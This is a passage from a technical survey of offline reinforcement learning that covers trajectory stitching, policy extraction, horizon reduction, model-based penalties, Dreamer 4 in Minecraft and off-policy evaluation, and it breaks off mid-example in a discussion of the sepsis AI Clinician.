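Suppose a delivery robot's log contains two trips. The first went from A through B to C and earned nothing. The second went from D through B to E and earned 10. Filtered cloning keeps only the second trip, so it has no example of what to do at A. A Decision Transformer conditioned on a return of 10 at A was trained only on a return of 0 there. But a critic learns from the second trip that B can lead to 10, and a Bellman update passes that value back to A through the first trip. The resulting policy goes from A through B to E, a route that is not in the log. Joining parts of trajectories in this way is called stitching.

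Stitching works only if the critic treats both trips as passing through the same state. With camera images, the critic has to generalize between two similar views of B. The state must also include everything that affects what the robot can do next. If the robot reached B on the first trip with an almost empty battery and the log did not record the battery level, the joined route may be impossible.

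*Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) illustrates the need for stitching. One objective in its method learns how long each recorded trajectory took by adding the lengths of its two halves. This is accurate but can only measure routes that someone took. To find shorter routes, a second objective stitches together segments from different trajectories. Removing either objective makes the results worse.

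An alternative that needs less computation than full offline learning is to estimate the value of the behavior policy and improve on it once. Kumar and colleagues tested this on Atari with noisy data, and it did significantly worse than conservative Q-learning (CQL), even though they chose its settings by running it in the games. A single improvement can favor an action that the behavior policy sometimes follows with a good continuation. If that continuation is rare in the data, it has little effect on the action's average value, so repeated updates are needed.

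### From a good critic to a good policy

These methods all aim to produce better values, but turning a critic into a policy is a separate step, called policy extraction. In a 2024 study, Park and colleagues trained critics with IQL, SARSA and a contrastive method, then extracted policies from each in different ways. They varied the amount of data for the critic and the policy separately, using 15,488 training runs across eight environments.

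They compared AWR, DDPG+BC and a sampling method that works much like BCQ, drawing candidate actions from a cloned policy and picking the one with the highest Q-value. DDPG+BC matched or beat AWR in 15 of 16 settings. These are some of the scores with an IQL critic:

| Task | AWR | DDPG+BC | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, from exploratory data | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Kitchen tasks with a robot arm | 80 | 86 | 75 |
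| Large maze with a four-legged robot | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Moving objects, from camera images | 23 | 20 | 14 |

Part of the reason is that AWR can only reweight logged actions, while DDPG+BC can follow the critic's slope a little beyond them, as in the example with a torque of 0.45. AWR also wastes data when its weights are very uneven. An action with weight e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight e², so a few records dominate and the policy overfits. And since every weight is positive, a large network may simply memorize all the logged actions, including the bad ones.

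Park and colleagues advise against using AWR at all, but their own results suggest some caution about that advice. AWR did best on the camera task, while sampling did best in the large maze, where the choice of critic also mattered more than the extraction method. Still, for anyone using IQL with AWR, changing the extraction step is worth trying before looking for a better critic.

They then tested whether policies fail on familiar states or on new ones. For six tasks, they compared each policy's actions with an expert's on the training data, on held-out data and on the states the policy itself reached. When the policies kept learning in the environment, performance in many tasks improved while the error on the training and held-out data stayed flat and the error on the policy's own states fell. The offline policy had apparently already learned what it could about the logged states and was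 failing on the new states it reached.

Wide coverage of states can be more valuable than near-perfect behavior in the log. When Park and colleagues collected data from an expert with added noise, performance generally improved as the noise spread the data over more states, even though the actions were worse. They also tried adjusting the policy's action at deployment by a small step in the direction that raises the critic's estimate, which helped on many tasks and took one extra line of code. This adjustment relies on the critic being accurate in unfamiliar states, which pessimistic methods avoid assuming, so it is riskier on real equipment than in a simulator.

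### Long tasks and very large logs

A much larger dataset might fix poor coverage. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested this with up to a billion steps, about a thousand times the usual size. They used four simulated tasks: arranging eight cubes with a robot arm, solving a 20-button puzzle, solving a 24-button puzzle, and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. They removed other difficulties where they could, giving the agent exact positions instead of images and leaving out goals that might require generalizing beyond the data.

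IQL, a contrastive method, behavioral cloning with a flow policy, and SAC+BC (a close relative of TD3+BC) failed to solve the full set of tasks. None could arrange the eight cubes at all, and performance often stopped improving well below 100 percent. A network 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters and 8 days of training, improved results on some tasks but did not fully solve them. The same methods generally did well with two cubes or 16 buttons, so data collection was not the obstacle.

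Park and colleagues attribute failures to the length of the tasks, since each Q-learning update passes on errors from the value estimates for later steps. They isolated the effect of length with a simulated combination lock, in which the agent must choose the correct one of two actions in every state or return to the start. The data covered every action evenly, so missing data could not explain a failure.

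With 4,096 states, the estimate at the start depends on a chain of about 4,100 updates. If each update added an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the total error would be 41. An n-step target sums the next n recorded rewards before using an estimate, so n = 64 would reduce the chain to 64 updates and the total error to 0.64. In the experiment, one-step learning had much larger Q-value errors than 64-step learning, although their training losses were similar. A critic can therefore have a low training loss and still be inaccurate over a long task.

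The policy also has a horizon problem, because the right action may depend on a goal far away. SHARSA, the method that Park and colleagues propose, shortens both horizons:

1. A high-level policy, trained by cloning, proposes several subgoals that logged trajectories reached n steps later.
2. A critic trained on n-step targets picks the most promising subgoal.
3. A low-level policy, also trained by cloning, chooses actions that lead there.

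A variant called double SHARSA also uses a critic to choose among low-level actions. Together, the two versions were the only approach to make real progress on all four tasks, though they did not master them all. SHARSA picks subgoals by sampling because following the critic's gradient makes little sense when a button can only be on or off. Replacing the sampling with DDPG+BC made the results worse, especially on the puzzles, so the 2024 advice to prefer DDPG+BC does not apply to choosing subgoals.

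Jeon and Lee shorten the chain by repeatedly splitting each recorded route in half and training on the shortest pieces first. A route of 1,024 steps then needs only 10 levels of estimates.

### What a shorter horizon can hide

In *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nidadala and Guthi (2026) replied that shortening the horizon can remove the information needed to tell good policies from bad ones. They considered learners that use only trajectory segments of a fixed length H, and constructed three small examples in which even unlimited data does not help.

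In one example, the agent chooses left or right at the start, then follows what looks like the same path for more than H steps. Left ends with a reward of 1 and right with 0. If the training windows begin after the choice and stop before the end, they look identical for both actions. In a second example, the two paths differ, but the learned representation maps both to the same features, so the windows again look identical.

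In the remaining example, a greedy action earns a reward of 1 at each step but causes a penalty at the end. With H = 10 and a penalty of 100, the greedy policy earns 11 within the window and −89 overall, while the patient policy earns 0. A learner that counts only rewards inside the window chooses the greedy policy.

Nidadala and Guthi call a problem H-sufficient if windows of length H contain enough information to identify the best policy. Their result is theoretical, with no experiments, and they present it as complementing the scaling experiments, not contradicting them.

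The examples do not apply directly to SHARSA, because its n-step targets end with an estimate of the value beyond the window. A late penalty can therefore still affect earlier decisions, as its effect spreads back one window at a time. This works only if the state includes whatever affects later rewards, such as whether the agent has acted greedily. If it does not, one-step Q-learning fails too. Decision Transformer also uses windows, but its return-to-go includes rewards after the window ends.

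SHARSA also assumes that short stretches of the log are nearly optimal, a weakness that Park and colleagues acknowledge. If a good first action is followed by several poor ones, the n-step target undervalues the first action because it includes the rewards from the poor ones. A longer window reduces accumulated error but makes the critic's estimates depend more on the logged behavior, so the best length depends on both the task and the quality of the log.

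### Results on current benchmarks

For several years, researchers compared offline methods mainly on D4RL, a 2020 collection of logged datasets that includes simulated walking, mazes, a robot hand and kitchen tasks. The 2026 paper *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* describes D4RL's standard tasks as saturated as of 2024, so a high score on them no longer distinguishes methods well.

OGBench, released by Park and colleagues, has largely replaced earlier benchmarks. It was designed for agents that receive a goal, and its datasets test different abilities. According to *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026), the "navigate" and "play" data contain coherent, near-expert behavior, the "stitch" data require joining segments, and the "noisy" data test robustness to less structured exploration. OGBench also has a version with fixed goals for ordinary reward-based methods. *Offline Reinforcement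 Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) describes its standard set as 10 environments with five tasks each.

*Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives scores for a four-legged robot in two mazes. These are averages over the five tasks in each:

| Method | Large maze | Giant maze |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 10.6 | 0.2 |
| IQL | 53.4 | 4.0 |
| FQL | 78.6 | 8.6 |
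| ReBRAC | 80.8 | 26.2 |
| ALBUM | 89.8 | 28.1 |

FQL trains a flow policy that is regularized towards the data, ReBRAC is a refined version of TD3+BC, and ALBUM is the paper's new method. ReBRAC is simple but still performs well against newer methods. ALBUM's average in the giant maze combines very uneven scores, including 76 on one task and 0 on another.

The ranking changes with the task. On the first four tasks in which a robot arm moves two cubes, *Retimed Bellman Flows* (2026) reports average scores of 7 for IQL, 31 for FQL and 69 for Value Flows, a newer method. The paper's own method averages 74, but this uses the best version from each training run, which someone with only logged data could not identify. On five of the hardest long tasks, Jeon and Lee report raising the best average from 55 to 64.

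The older methods remain in use as components. *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class* (2026) adds its technique to TD3+BC, ReBRAC and IQL and tests the combinations on 50 OGBench tasks. Most such comparisons use logs of one to five million steps, and the billion-step experiments suggest that a method's rank on these smaller logs may not predict its performance with far more data or on longer tasks. Researchers commonly tune settings on one task in each environment by running the policy in the simulator. An engineer who has only a log should therefore expect lower scores than those reported.

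## Learned models trained only on logged data

Another way to use a log is to fit a model of the environment to it and train the policy inside that model. The policy can then try actions that aren't in the log, and the model predicts what would follow.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, give several reasons why learned models should suit logged data. A model learns from every recorded step, even when almost all rewards are zero. Its training targets are recorded outcomes, whereas a critic's targets include its own estimates. A model can also help when the new task differs from the one in the log. Yu and colleagues tested this on a log of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, by replacing the recorded rewards with rewards for jumping. The best logged trajectory scored 1,809 under the new rewards. The best model-free method scored 1,070, unmodified MBPO scored 2,971, and MOPO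 scored 4,017.

The method failed on a second task, in which the four-legged Ant had to run at an angle of 30 degrees. MBPO scored 14, while the best logged trajectory scored 2,312.

### Errors that nothing corrects

In online training, a policy that exploits a model error soon acts on it in the real environment. The resulting data differ from the model's predictions, and the next round of training corrects the model. When the model is trained only on logged data, no new data corrects the error, so the policy can keep moving towards the region where the model is most wrong.

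In the machine example, one log contains no replacements. A model trained on it might generalize from repairs and predict that replacing a broken machine earns 60 dollars that week, when it really loses 50. In that model, replacing a broken machine is worth 468 dollars and repairing it 433, so the policy replaces the machine at every breakdown. Q-learning produced the same bad policy from that log.

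### Three ways to add caution

MOPO lowers the predicted reward wherever the model is uncertain and then trains the policy as MBPO does:

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here r̂ is the predicted reward, u is an estimate of the model's error, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose u is 0 for the well-recorded actions and 3 for replacement. The penalty then changes which action wins:

| λ | Penalized profit from replacing | Value of replacing | Value of repairing | Choice |
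|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 468 | 433 | Replace |
| 10 | 30 | 366 | 354 | Replace |
| 20 | 0 | 295 | 308 | Repair |

The penalty can also reject a good action. If a new machine cost only $70, replacement would earn $30 that week and be the better choice. Even if the model predicted this correctly, λ = 20 would lower the predicted $30 to −$30, and the owner would keep repairing.

Yu and colleagues prove that if u is never smaller than the model's true error and λ is large enough, a policy's penalized return in the model is never higher than its real return. When u bounds the total variation distance, the required λ is γ · r_max / (1 − γ). For γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, that is 99, so an uncertainty of 0.01 subtracts 0.99 from the reward for a step. Because this penalty is so large, engineers tune λ in practice instead of using the theoretical value.

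The practical version of u, which is the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts, also has no guarantee. It can include randomness in the outcomes, so if 40 percent of maintained machines fail, MOPO may penalize maintenance for that randomness, however many records show that rate.

*MOReL* (2020) sets a hard limit instead. It divides state-action pairs into known and unknown ones. An unknown pair earns a reward of −κ and leads to an artificial state called HALT, which the policy can never leave. With κ = 100, replacement is worth at most −100, whatever profit the model predicts. According to *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), MOReL treats a pair as unknown if the largest average distance between any two of its networks' next-state predictions exceeds a threshold. Yu and colleagues argue that MOPO's softer penalty has an advantage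 because it lets the policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar states.

Both methods depend on a good estimate of uncertainty, which is hard to get from neural networks. *COMBO* (2021) avoids the estimate by applying the idea of conservative Q-learning (CQL) to imagined data. Replacement appears in the imagined rollouts but never in the log, so COMBO lowers its estimated value. How strongly it lowers such values is still a setting, and *COMBO* lists choosing settings from the log alone as an open problem.

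MOPO's penalty, MOReL's early stop and COMBO's critic update act on different parts of training, so an engineer can use them together. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides a framework that can combine all three.

### Why a perfect model can make the policy worse

Uncertainty penalties are usually said to protect the policy from model errors. If that were their only function, a perfect model would need no penalty and would produce the best policy. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by replacing the learned model with the simulator itself and changing nothing else. The penalties fell to zero because a perfect model has no uncertainty.

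The table shows scores for MOBILE, a leading penalty method, and RAVL, the paper's method. A random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. A "medium" log comes from a half-trained policy, and a "medium-expert" log adds data from a better policy.

| Log | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, perfect model | RAVL, perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
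| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

Sims and colleagues traced the collapse to short rollouts. Suppose the log covers positions 0 to 10 in a corridor, and every imagined rollout starts at a logged position and lasts five steps. The policy can reach position 14 on the fourth step and act there on the fifth, so the critic learns the value of position 14. It can reach position 15 only on the last step, and the rollout ends before it acts there. No update trains the value of position 15, yet the update for position 14 uses that value in its target.

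Position 15 is an edge-of-reach state, meaning the policy can reach it only on the last step of a rollout. If the critic's value estimate there is 50 too high and γ = 0.99, updates carry an error of 47.5 back to position 10. The policy then heads for position 15. Since a network generalizes between similar states, raising the estimate for position 14 can also raise the one for position 15, and the estimates may grow without limit.

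Two further results support this explanation. In a simple task of moving a point around a plane, with exact rules, the values exploded when training used 10-step rollouts instead of full 30-step episodes. When Sims and colleagues inserted the correct values at edge-of-reach states only, which made up 0.4 percent of the states in training, the policy learned the task. On the benchmark, the rewards in the learned model stayed below 10, but they would have had to be around 100 million to explain the critic's values.

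The penalties therefore seem to have worked partly by accident. A model is most uncertain far from the logged data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to be, so penalizing uncertain steps also lowers the estimated value of reaching those states. A more accurate model can then produce a worse policy, because it shrinks the penalty that was limiting the critic's value estimates.

RAVL deals with the untrained values directly by training several critics and using the lowest of their estimates in each target. The estimates differ most at states the critics have not been trained on, so the lowest estimate is most cautious there. With a learned model, RAVL performed about as well as MOBILE.

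Sims and colleagues overstate their evidence when they conclude that all existing methods fail with a perfect model. Scores on HalfCheetah fell only moderately or not at all, and COMBO's penalty on values would remain even if the model had no uncertainty. They also acknowledge that models for this benchmark are very accurate. On a harder system, model errors may cause more of the failures, and a method may need to be cautious about both the model's predictions and the value estimates.

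### Long rollouts without a penalty

Another remedy for untrained values is to make the rollouts longer, so that the value at the end counts for less. With γ = 0.99, discounting shrinks an error in that value to 95 percent of its size over 5 steps, 53 percent over 64 and less than 1 percent over 512. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) based their method, NEUBAY, on this observation.

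NEUBAY maximizes the average return over many plausible models, without an uncertainty penalty, whereas pessimistic methods optimize for something close to the worst model that fits the log. NEUBAY approximates the range of plausible models with 100 networks and uses one, picked at random, for each entire rollout. The policy has a memory, so it can learn to recognize from recent results which kind of environment it is in.

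Ni and colleagues illustrate the reasoning with two slot machines. In the log, machine A pays out half the time and machine B is never played. A strongly penalized policy always plays A. Suppose B is equally likely to pay out 80 or 20 percent of the time, and the player has 100 plays. A policy with memory can try B ten times and then keep the better machine. If ten tries are enough to tell which is better, this policy wins 80 times on average when B is better and 47 when B is worse, compared with 50 for always playing A.

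Those ten tries happen on the real system after deployment, which is acceptable with slot machines but not with drug doses. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the penalty where safety matters.

Rollouts of hundreds of steps also need protection from compounding error. NEUBAY ends a rollout when the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the log. It also uses layer normalization inside the model, which fixes the size of the internal signals and so limits how far one prediction can move the state. The total distance moved can then grow at most linearly with the number of steps, instead of exponentially. In a HalfCheetah test, predicted states diverged after about 10 steps without layer normalization and stayed bounded with it.

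In 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the longest quarter of rollouts ran for at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. When Ni and colleagues stopped rollouts earlier by lowering the threshold to the 90th percentile of disagreement in the log, the average score on D4RL's walking and running tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and the critic greatly overestimated returns. Janner and colleagues had found 500-step rollouts useless in MBPO, but they used a fixed length and had neither safeguard.

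Overall, NEUBAY was competitive but not the best method. Its 80.1 compares with 83.6 for the best pessimistic method, and on NeoRL, a benchmark with narrower logs, it scored 64.7 against 73.3. It had the highest average score on 7 of 33 datasets, with 3 of those leads statistically significant. Its results depended on the type of log:

| Type of log | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best |
|---|---|---|
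| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

It scored 54.2 on Hopper's medium log, which is narrow, and a suitable penalty raised the score to 105.8. In mazes with a four-legged robot, however, even a small penalty made the results much worse. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset by running the policies in the real environment, as is common in the field.

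Long rollouts can also work with a penalty. ADM-v2, another 2026 method, runs its model for whole episodes of up to 1,000 steps. Ni and colleagues report that long rollouts were most useful in their tests when the penalty was strong, and that very long ones could hurt performance when it was weak.

### Dreamer 4: learning Minecraft from recordings

DreamerV3 found diamonds in Minecraft by playing the game. Its successor, Dreamer 4, had to learn from recordings alone. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, used 2,541 hours of play that OpenAI had collected from paid players, with the screen images and the mouse and keyboard actions. Training has three phases:

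1. A large transformer learns to predict the next images from earlier images and actions.
2. The same network learns to copy the players' actions and to predict rewards for 20 tasks, such as mining iron ore.
3. The policy practices inside the model, which no longer changes, and learns from the predicted rewards.

In the third phase, Dreamer 4 penalizes the policy for moving away from a frozen copy of the cloned policy. The penalty is 0.3 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ π(a) · ln[π(a) / π₀(a)], where π is the new policy and π₀ is the clone. Dreamer 4 does not estimate the model's uncertainty.

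Suppose the clone digs half the time, walks 49 percent of the time and jumps into lava 1 percent of the time. A policy that always digs has a divergence from the clone of ln 2 = 0.69, while one that always jumps has a divergence of ln 100 = 4.6. The penalty is therefore small when the policy drops something the players often did, but large when it regularly does something they rarely did. This keeps the policy near situations in the recordings used to train the model.

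Training also uses only the sign of the advantage, that is, whether an imagined result was better or worse than expected. A hugely inflated estimate therefore influences the policy no more than a slightly positive one.

Hafner and colleagues tested each agent in 1,000 one-hour episodes. Each episode began in a random world with no items. The comparison included a policy that they made by fine-tuning Gemma 3, a vision-language model, to copy the players. These are the percentages of episodes in which each agent obtained an item:

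| Item | Fine-tuned Gemma 3 | Dreamer 4 before imagined practice | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ingot | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

In the middle column, cloning worked better when it started from a model trained to predict video than when it started from Gemma 3. Practice inside the learned model then raised the success rate for iron pickaxes from 16.9 to 29.0 percent. This increase is the stronger evidence that training in a model can improve on cloning without any steps in the real environment, because it rests on hundreds of successes.

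The 0.7 percent success rate for diamonds represents seven episodes. If the agent had been equally likely to find diamonds before and after imagined practice, the chance of all seven successes coming after it would be about 1 in 128, so the improvement is probably real. A policy trained only on recordings can sometimes complete a task that takes an experienced player about 24,000 actions, but this agent fails more than 99 percent of the time. It also followed a fixed list of prompts for which item to pursue next, so it did not have to work out the plan itself.

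DreamerV3's result is not directly comparable to Dreamer 4's, because DreamerV3 trained by interacting with the game, received its inventory as data, and could craft items with a single command. Dreamer 4 had to read the screen and craft with the mouse.

The world model is also far from a complete copy of the game. When a person played inside it, 14 of 16 short tasks worked, including building a wall and riding a boat, but its memory covers only 9.6 seconds. Items in the inventory also sometimes change for no reason, which is a serious fault in a task that depends on collecting the right materials.

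Recordings without actions can provide much of the training data. When the model was given actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, its predictions of what an action would do achieved 85 or 100 percent of the improvement gained from having actions for all the hours, depending on the measure of image quality. This could matter for robots, since videos are much easier to find than records of motor commands. Hafner and colleagues also trained the model on 180 hours of robot recordings, and people could steer the arm in its predictions to pick up objects and flip a bowl. They tested only these predictions, not a policy on a real robot.

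## Testing an offline policy and improving it online

Hafner and colleagues could measure how good Dreamer 4 was by running it for a thousand hours of Minecraft, but a hospital can't test a policy this way. Offline training usually produces dozens of candidate policies, one for each combination of algorithm, settings and random seed, and an engineer has to choose one before trying any of them.

Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's return from data that another policy collected. The estimate has high variance if another dataset of the same size could easily have produced a very different estimate. It is biased if the average estimate over many such datasets would be too high or too low.

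### Estimating a return from the log

Importance sampling keeps the recorded returns and reweights them. Each episode gets the weight

w = π(a₁|s₁)/β(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂)/β(a₂|s₂) × …

where π is the candidate policy and β the behavior policy. An episode that the candidate would produce twice as often as the behavior policy counts double. The average of the weighted returns has no bias, provided that the engineer knows β and that β had some chance of taking every action the candidate takes.

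Its variance can be enormous. Suppose the behavior policy chose uniformly among four actions, and the candidate is a fixed plan of ten actions. A logged episode matches the plan with probability (1/4)¹⁰, about one in a million. A matching episode gets a weight of 1,048,576 and all others get zero. If the plan always earns a return of 1, a log of a million episodes leads to one of these estimates:

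| Matching episodes | Probability | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.5% | 0 |
| 1 | 36.7% | 1.05 |
| 2 | 17.5% | 2.10 |
| 3 or more | 7.2% | 3.15 or more |

The average over many such logs is exactly 1, but the engineer has only one log. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 105 million episodes. The method works much better when the new policy differs only slightly from the behavior policy. If the behavior policy had followed the plan 80 percent of the time at each step, 11 percent of the episodes would match.

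Two refinements can reduce the variance of the estimate. One weights each reward using only the actions taken up to that point, so the weight on an early reward depends on just a few actions. The other divides the weighted total by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes, which keeps the estimate within the range of recorded returns but adds some bias. Even with both, the variance is often too high for the estimate to be useful, according to *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Tutorial, Review, and Perspectives on Open Problems* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020).

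Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) trains a new critic for the candidate policy, with the target r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′)). Unlike the target in Q-learning, this one doesn't use the maximum estimate over actions. FQE has low variance because it learns from every recorded step, even when the whole episode doesn't match the policy. But its estimate is biased if π(s′) is an action missing from the log. In the machine log without replacements, the missing data distorts the test just as it distorted the training. A new critic that also starts from 400 for replacing a broken machine would value "maintain and replace" at 400 dollars, when the policy is worth 162.

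Model-based evaluation fits a model to the log, runs the candidate policy in it and averages the predicted returns. Running enough rollouts makes the random error in this average negligible, but the model's errors compound over each rollout and bias the estimate. A candidate trained in the same model will also look better than it is if it exploits that model's errors.

Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, combine the approaches by starting from a critic's or model's prediction and using importance weights only to correct it. For example, suppose a task has a single decision, the candidate policy's action always earns 1, the critic predicts 0.9, and the log contains that action a quarter of the time. Plain importance sampling gives 4 when the logged action matches the candidate's and 0 otherwise. The doubly robust estimator gives 0.9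 + 4 × (1 − 0.9) = 1.3 when they match and 0.9 otherwise. Both average 1, but the standard deviation falls from 1.73 to 0.17. Over a long task, however, the weights can grow large enough to turn small prediction errors into large corrections.

### How well the estimates rank policies

An engineer who only wants to choose between policies does not need to know each policy's exact return. In *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021) therefore measure rank correlation and regret as well as the size of the error in the estimates. Rank correlation is 1 if the estimates put the policies in the right order and −1 if they reverse it. Regret is the return lost by deploying the policy with the highest estimate instead of the best one. To find the true order, they ran every policy for at least 1,000 episodes.

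Goli, Gimelfarb and colleagues (2025), in *STITCH-OPE*, compared several estimators on five simulated control tasks. The three walking and running tasks came with logs from half-trained policies and ten candidates of varying skill. These are some of the rank correlations:

| Task | Importance sampling | FQE | Learned model | Doubly robust | STITCH-OPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | −0.06 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
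| Walker2d | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.57 | −0.03 | 0.32 | −0.48 | 0.87 |
| Pendulum | −0.60 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Acrobot | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.82 |

None of the four standard estimators was reliable on all five tasks. On Pendulum, importance sampling ranked the policies mostly backwards, and its normalized regret was 0.98, compared with 0.03 for FQE. On HalfCheetah, importance sampling did better, with a regret of 0.03 compared with 0.36 for FQE. An engineer with only logged data would not know which case applied.

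STITCH-OPE, the new method, trains a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, on short pieces of logged trajectories. It steers each new piece it generates towards actions the candidate policy would take and away from those the behavior policy would take, then joins the pieces end to end. Pieces of eight steps worked best, since longer ones are harder to recombine and shorter ones accumulate more error. STITCH-OPE outperformed the other methods by a large margin, but its inventors ran the comparison, and all the tasks were simulated.

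Task length affects which standard estimator is best. In a separate test on Hopper, importance sampling had the smallest error of the four estimators over 128 steps, and the learned model had the smallest over 1,000 steps. All the errors grew with task length.

Off-policy evaluation is also less reliable for policies that stray further from the logged behavior. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Paine, Paduraru and colleagues, 2020) found that a newly trained critic ranked policies better than the critics learned during policy training. Its rank correlation exceeded 0.9 on most tasks for behavior cloning and for CRR, another method that stays close to the logged behavior. For D4PG, which is less constrained to do so, the correlation on locomotion tasks was quite low. Off-policy evaluation therefore works best for cautious policies, which are also the least likely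 to behave unexpectedly.

A biased critic can still be used to pick a good policy if it underestimates the value of all the candidates by similar amounts. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) covers holding buses at stops to keep them evenly spaced. The researchers chose among policies by the average critic value at the end of training. Those values were lower than the returns in simulation, but the chosen policy still performed well there. The same rule would have failed for the robot arm in the section on offline methods.

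### The trials behind published scores

Most researchers avoid this difficulty by running the trained policies in the simulator and reporting the best one. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, calculated how much this helps. For a given number of trials, they estimated the best score that an engineer could expect from trying that many randomly chosen policies. On Hopper, the expected returns were:

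| Policies tried | Cloning | CQL | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,794 | 1,773 | 11 |
| 3 | 2,179 | 2,072 | 24 |
| 4 | – | 2,161 | 30 |
| 8 | – | 2,391 | 46 |
| 30 | – | 2,832 | 78 |

An engineer who can try only one policy would do about as well with cloning as with conservative Q-learning (CQL), even though a paper would normally report 2,179 for cloning and 2,832 for CQL. These scores also overstate CQL's advantage because cloning had only three settings to choose from. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov found similar reversals in finance and energy tasks.

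Their calculation assumes that one trial reveals a policy's true average return. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, instead count single episodes, whose returns depend partly on luck. In their protocol, a program chooses which of eight candidate policies to run after each episode, favoring those with high or uncertain averages. More episodes sometimes led to a worse choice. On Hopper, some policies had a lower average return than others but a higher maximum, so a lucky first episode made them look best. Jackson and colleagues call these distractor policies.

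Luck also inflates the score of the policy that does best in testing, just as errors inflate the highest of several Q-values. The score reported for that policy should therefore come from a new set of trials.

Under this protocol, ReBRAC and IQL were the strongest of ten older algorithms. Outside the locomotion tasks, MOPO, MOReL and COMBO never ranked above sixth and did not beat cloning. Some researchers now publish results for several trial budgets. For example, *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its method succeeded in one maze 80 percent of the time after 35 trial episodes and 84 percent after 200. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found across 114 datasets that the choice of tasks can also change a ranking.

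### When the log omits the reason for a decision

All these estimators assume that the recorded state includes everything that influenced both the decision and its result. When the state omits such a factor, the estimates are confounded. Suppose the machine makes a grinding noise in half of all weeks. The operator hears it and maintains the machine only in those weeks, but the log does not include the noise.

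| Machine | Failure chance with maintenance | Failure chance without | Operator's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0.2 | 0.5 | Skip |
| Grinding | 0.6 | 0.9 | Maintain |

Maintenance lowers the chance of failure by 30 percentage points in both cases. In the log, however, 60 percent of maintained machines fail and only 50 percent of unmaintained ones do. Maintenance therefore appears to earn 20 dollars a week and skipping it 50, but the true averages over all weeks are 40 and 30. A learner would stop maintaining the machine, and FQE or a learned model would also rate skipping maintenance as the better policy.

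A larger log would make the answer more precise but still wrong. Nobody ever skipped maintenance on a grinding machine or maintained a quiet one. Because the operator didn't record the noise, this pattern isn't visible in the log, and coverage looks excellent since each action makes up half of the entries. Choosing the action by coin flip in a small share of weeks would allow a fair comparison, even without recording the noise.

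### The sepsis case

The best-known dispute over offline evaluation concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and, if blood pressure stays too low, with drugs called vasopressors that raise it. The right balance is still under debate, and more than 40 percent of hospital patients with septic shock die, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020).

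Komorowski and colleagues trained the AI Clinician, a policy for treating sepsis, on hospital records (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care*, 2018). The training data covered 17,083 patients in Boston (*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 2023). The researchers divided each stay into four-hour blocks and sorted patients into 750 states by their measurements. In each block, the AI Clinician recommends doses of fluid and vasopressor. Its reward depends on whether the patient survives.

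Komorowski and colleagues reported that the policy's estimated value was reliably higher than that of the doctors' treatment. In a separate set of American patients, mortality was lowest where the doctors' doses happened to match the recommended ones. One review, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care*, said such results suggest that dosing by machine learning improves outcomes far more than a human doctor's lifetime of experience does.

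The mortality comparison cannot support that. Imagine 1,000 mild and 1,000 severe cases, and a drug that helps both groups:

| Cases | Mortality without drug | Mortality with drug | Share given the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5% | 4% | 10% |
| Severe | 60% | 40% | 90% |

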